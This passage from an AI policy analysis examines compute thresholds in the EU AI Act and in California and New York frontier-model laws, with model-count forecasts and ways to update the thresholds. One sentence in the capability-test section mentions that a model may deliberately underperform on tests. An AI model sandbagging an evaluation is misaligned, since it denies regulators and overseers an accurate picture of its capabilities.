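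An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have allowed faster changes by having a state agency update the definition every year by regulation, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. (In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment, which appears to conflict with that provision.) The Commission, by contrast, can change its number itself but has no deadline for doing so.

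New York's original test required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some smaller models distilled from a larger one, meaning trained on the stronger model's outputs. The state later amended the test, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that the threshold is now identical to California's and includes later training. The heavier duties originally depended on a developer's spending on compute but now depend on its revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

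### More models each year

Models will eventually exceed a compute threshold that was above all of them when lawmakers chose it. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in 20 months. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) described 10^26 as above the frontier, and no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. By April 2025, outside estimates put two models over the threshold.

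Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold by 2028. They first assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023 and another analyst's forecast of 3.4-fold, which they gave three times as much weight. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, with the largest run taking between 5% and 50% of it. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges.

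| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | Models above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | New models that year within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The totals rise faster each year, while the number of new models close to the frontier hardly changes. Historically, models ten times as large have used about ten times as much compute in total, which is enough to train the same number of models. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore contains roughly 15 new models a year. Whenever the largest run grows tenfold, one more such range moves above a fixed threshold, and the number of new models crossing it each year rises by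 about 15.

By that rule of thumb, a regulator would receive four or five more models a year than planned if compute doubled in a single jump and then grew at the old rate. If the growth rate rose and stayed higher, the gap would keep widening.

The forecast matched the first results closely. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's database had 24. By April 2025 there were about 30, including two above 10^26. Linear interpolation between the median forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives 29 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. But the comparison covers less than four months, and Kumar and Manning published after most of those models had appeared. Later totals are harder to check because many closed models from 2026 have no usable compute estimate, and a count that omits them will be too low.

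Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and found that every observed count fell within its 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they built the model with data from the same years. The database also includes only notable models, so it misses some smaller ones, and the medians are probably too low.

These counts also don't measure how many models the EU will regulate. Some of the models will be available only in China, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But a company that modifies somebody else's model may have duties under the Act, which would add to the total.

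### The same capability below the line

Rising algorithmic efficiency causes the opposite problem. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP will need a ninth of that after two years, or about 10^24. A model with that capability would then be well below the EU's threshold.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
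| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sixteenfold a year | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Sixtyfold a year | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |

The slowest rate comes from the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law but warns that its fixed compute threshold can stop matching the capability it was meant to catch. The two fastest are Aaron Scher's estimates of catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure here because the threshold fails when other developers can reproduce an existing capability with little compute.

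Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that distils or compresses a larger model must take the original model's training compute into account when working out whether the new one is a general-purpose model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This stops a developer from escaping the definition by shrinking a model, but it does not address a rival that reaches the same capability independently with better algorithms.

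Inference compute also falls outside the count, so two models just below the line may differ greatly in what they can do.

Growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to regulate only the leading developers, while growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model with a given capability. Heim and Koessler point out that growth in efficiency can also be a reason to raise it, because better algorithms bring useful training runs within reach of startups and universities, which would then face duties meant for large companies. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model at the threshold without making that model any more dangerous.

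The EU AI Act is ambiguous about whether its compute threshold should rise or fall over time. It defines the capabilities of concern as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a group that changes as the frontier advances. On that reading, the threshold should rise. But Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons for amending it, and these would ordinarily be a reason to lower it.

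### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators can't examine every model closely, so they need an easy way to set aside the great majority that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Training compute is simple to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can confirm it without revealing trade secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small developers. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods produce a less capable model with less compute.

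They compare a compute threshold with other rules that use a crude number to start a more careful assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they pose. Similarly, a compute threshold should lead to reports and tests, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. A developer that took precautions because of its compute should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also want a threshold to trigger scrutiny and to include a way to update it.

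As with the safeguard, the right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so regulators can set a filter low if scrutiny imposes little burden. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as examining a harmless one, a regulator should examine any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the law asks only for a short report, and a miss is 99 times as bad as requiring that report for a harmless model, the cut-off is 1%. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds.

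According to Heim and Koessler, Sara Hooker (2024) questions the link between training compute and risk and argues that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that her paper neglects how regulators use thresholds, which is to start an inquiry. That is a good answer where the threshold catches too many models, because further scrutiny can clear the harmless ones, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, since nobody examines it. The Commission can designate such a model if it learns of it. California's legislature acknowledged the gap in its own law, noting that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

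Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the largest general case they knew. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so California's broader count now looks like the better choice.

### Ways to move the line

Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as Google's Gemini Ultra did in 2023. Each year after that, the largest run grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. The table compares three rules after two years. It assumes 15 new models per tenfold range of compute and uses the invented developer's response coefficient of 0.5.

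| Rule | Threshold after two years | New models above it each year | Horizon of a model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^25 FLOP | about 10 | 1 (baseline) |
| Fixed number | 10^25 FLOP | about 29 | 3 times as long |
| One fifth of the largest run | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | about 10 | 12 times as long |
| Lowered in step with efficiency | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | about 43 | unchanged |

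No rule based on compute can hold constant both the regulator's workload and the capability of models at the threshold. A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the workload steady, but the models the law doesn't cover become much more capable. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient prevents that, but leaves the regulator with four times as many models to oversee.

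**Periodic review** can account for either kind of drift and for better knowledge of which models are dangerous. Companies know the threshold until the next decision, but not what that decision will be. The main drawback is delay. If a recommendation takes a year to become law, then at the rates above the largest run grows fourfold in that time and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators consider a change at least every couple of months. That would be quick enough, but a developer might plan a run under one rule and finish it under another.

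Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the state's yearly review as an answer to "scope creep", in which more and more developers cross the law's threshold. The department conducting the review must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a fixed number over a test based on estimates of efficiency.

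**A relative threshold** follows the largest training run automatically, so it adjusts to both level shifts and growth shifts in compute. It doesn't account for efficiency, and it makes one company's duties depend on the size of another's run, which may be secret. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the largest known run at the start of a three-month period and apply the resulting threshold to models trained in that period. A single huge run could still exempt everyone else. If the threshold were one fifth of the largest run, a run six times as large as any before it would exempt models the size of the previous record-holder, even though they would be no safer than before.

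**Automatic indexing** changes the compute threshold by a formula. The simplest formula would divide it by three every year. Companies would know future thresholds in advance, but the thresholds would be wrong if efficiency grew at another rate. A formula based on measured efficiency would adjust for this, but the legal threshold would then depend on estimates of efficiency growth, which range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

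Switzerland's levy on carbon dioxide from heating fuels shows how a law can adjust automatically to a measured result. The government set emission targets in advance and stated how far the levy would rise if the country missed them. If emissions in 2014 were above 76% of the 1990 level, the levy would rise from 60 to 72 francs a tonne in 2016, or to 84 francs if they were above 78%. Emissions were above 78%, so the levy rose to 84 francs. Further missed targets raised it to 96 francs in 2018 and to 120 in 2022, the legal maximum.

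Fuel importers and their customers knew the possible rates in advance, and a larger miss led to a larger increase. The adjustment came two years after the emissions it responded to, which is tolerable for a tax on heating oil but slow for AI. It also relied on official emission figures that everyone accepted. Training compute might serve in the same way. For example, a law could require a threshold to triple the year after more than 30 new models crossed it in a single year. By the rule of thumb above, that would remove about seven models a year. To account for changes in training efficiency, the law could use a test result instead of an estimate, and lower the threshold tenfold if any model below it passed a stated test of dangerous capability.

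A capability test measures something closer to the danger than training compute, so it works however the developer achieved the result. But it is a much less certain legal trigger. A developer can't test a model before training it, small changes to a prompt can alter the score, and failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability. A model may also deliberately underperform. Heim and Koessler therefore want capability tests to follow the compute filter. That sequence suits models above the compute threshold, but regulators also need a power to designate models below it, like the Commission's.

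A money test limits the number of companies with heavy duties. New York's original threshold of $100 million in compute spending would have adjusted itself slightly, because the same money buys more compute as prices fall. But if the price of compute halves every two and a half years, $100 million buys only about 1.7 times as much after two years, while the largest run has grown sixteenfold. The revenue test that replaced New York's spending test for large developers is easier to check, since companies already keep accounts. It protects small firms as more of them cross 10^26, but last year's sales are a poor guide to a model's capabilities. A new company with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the heaviest duties in both states.
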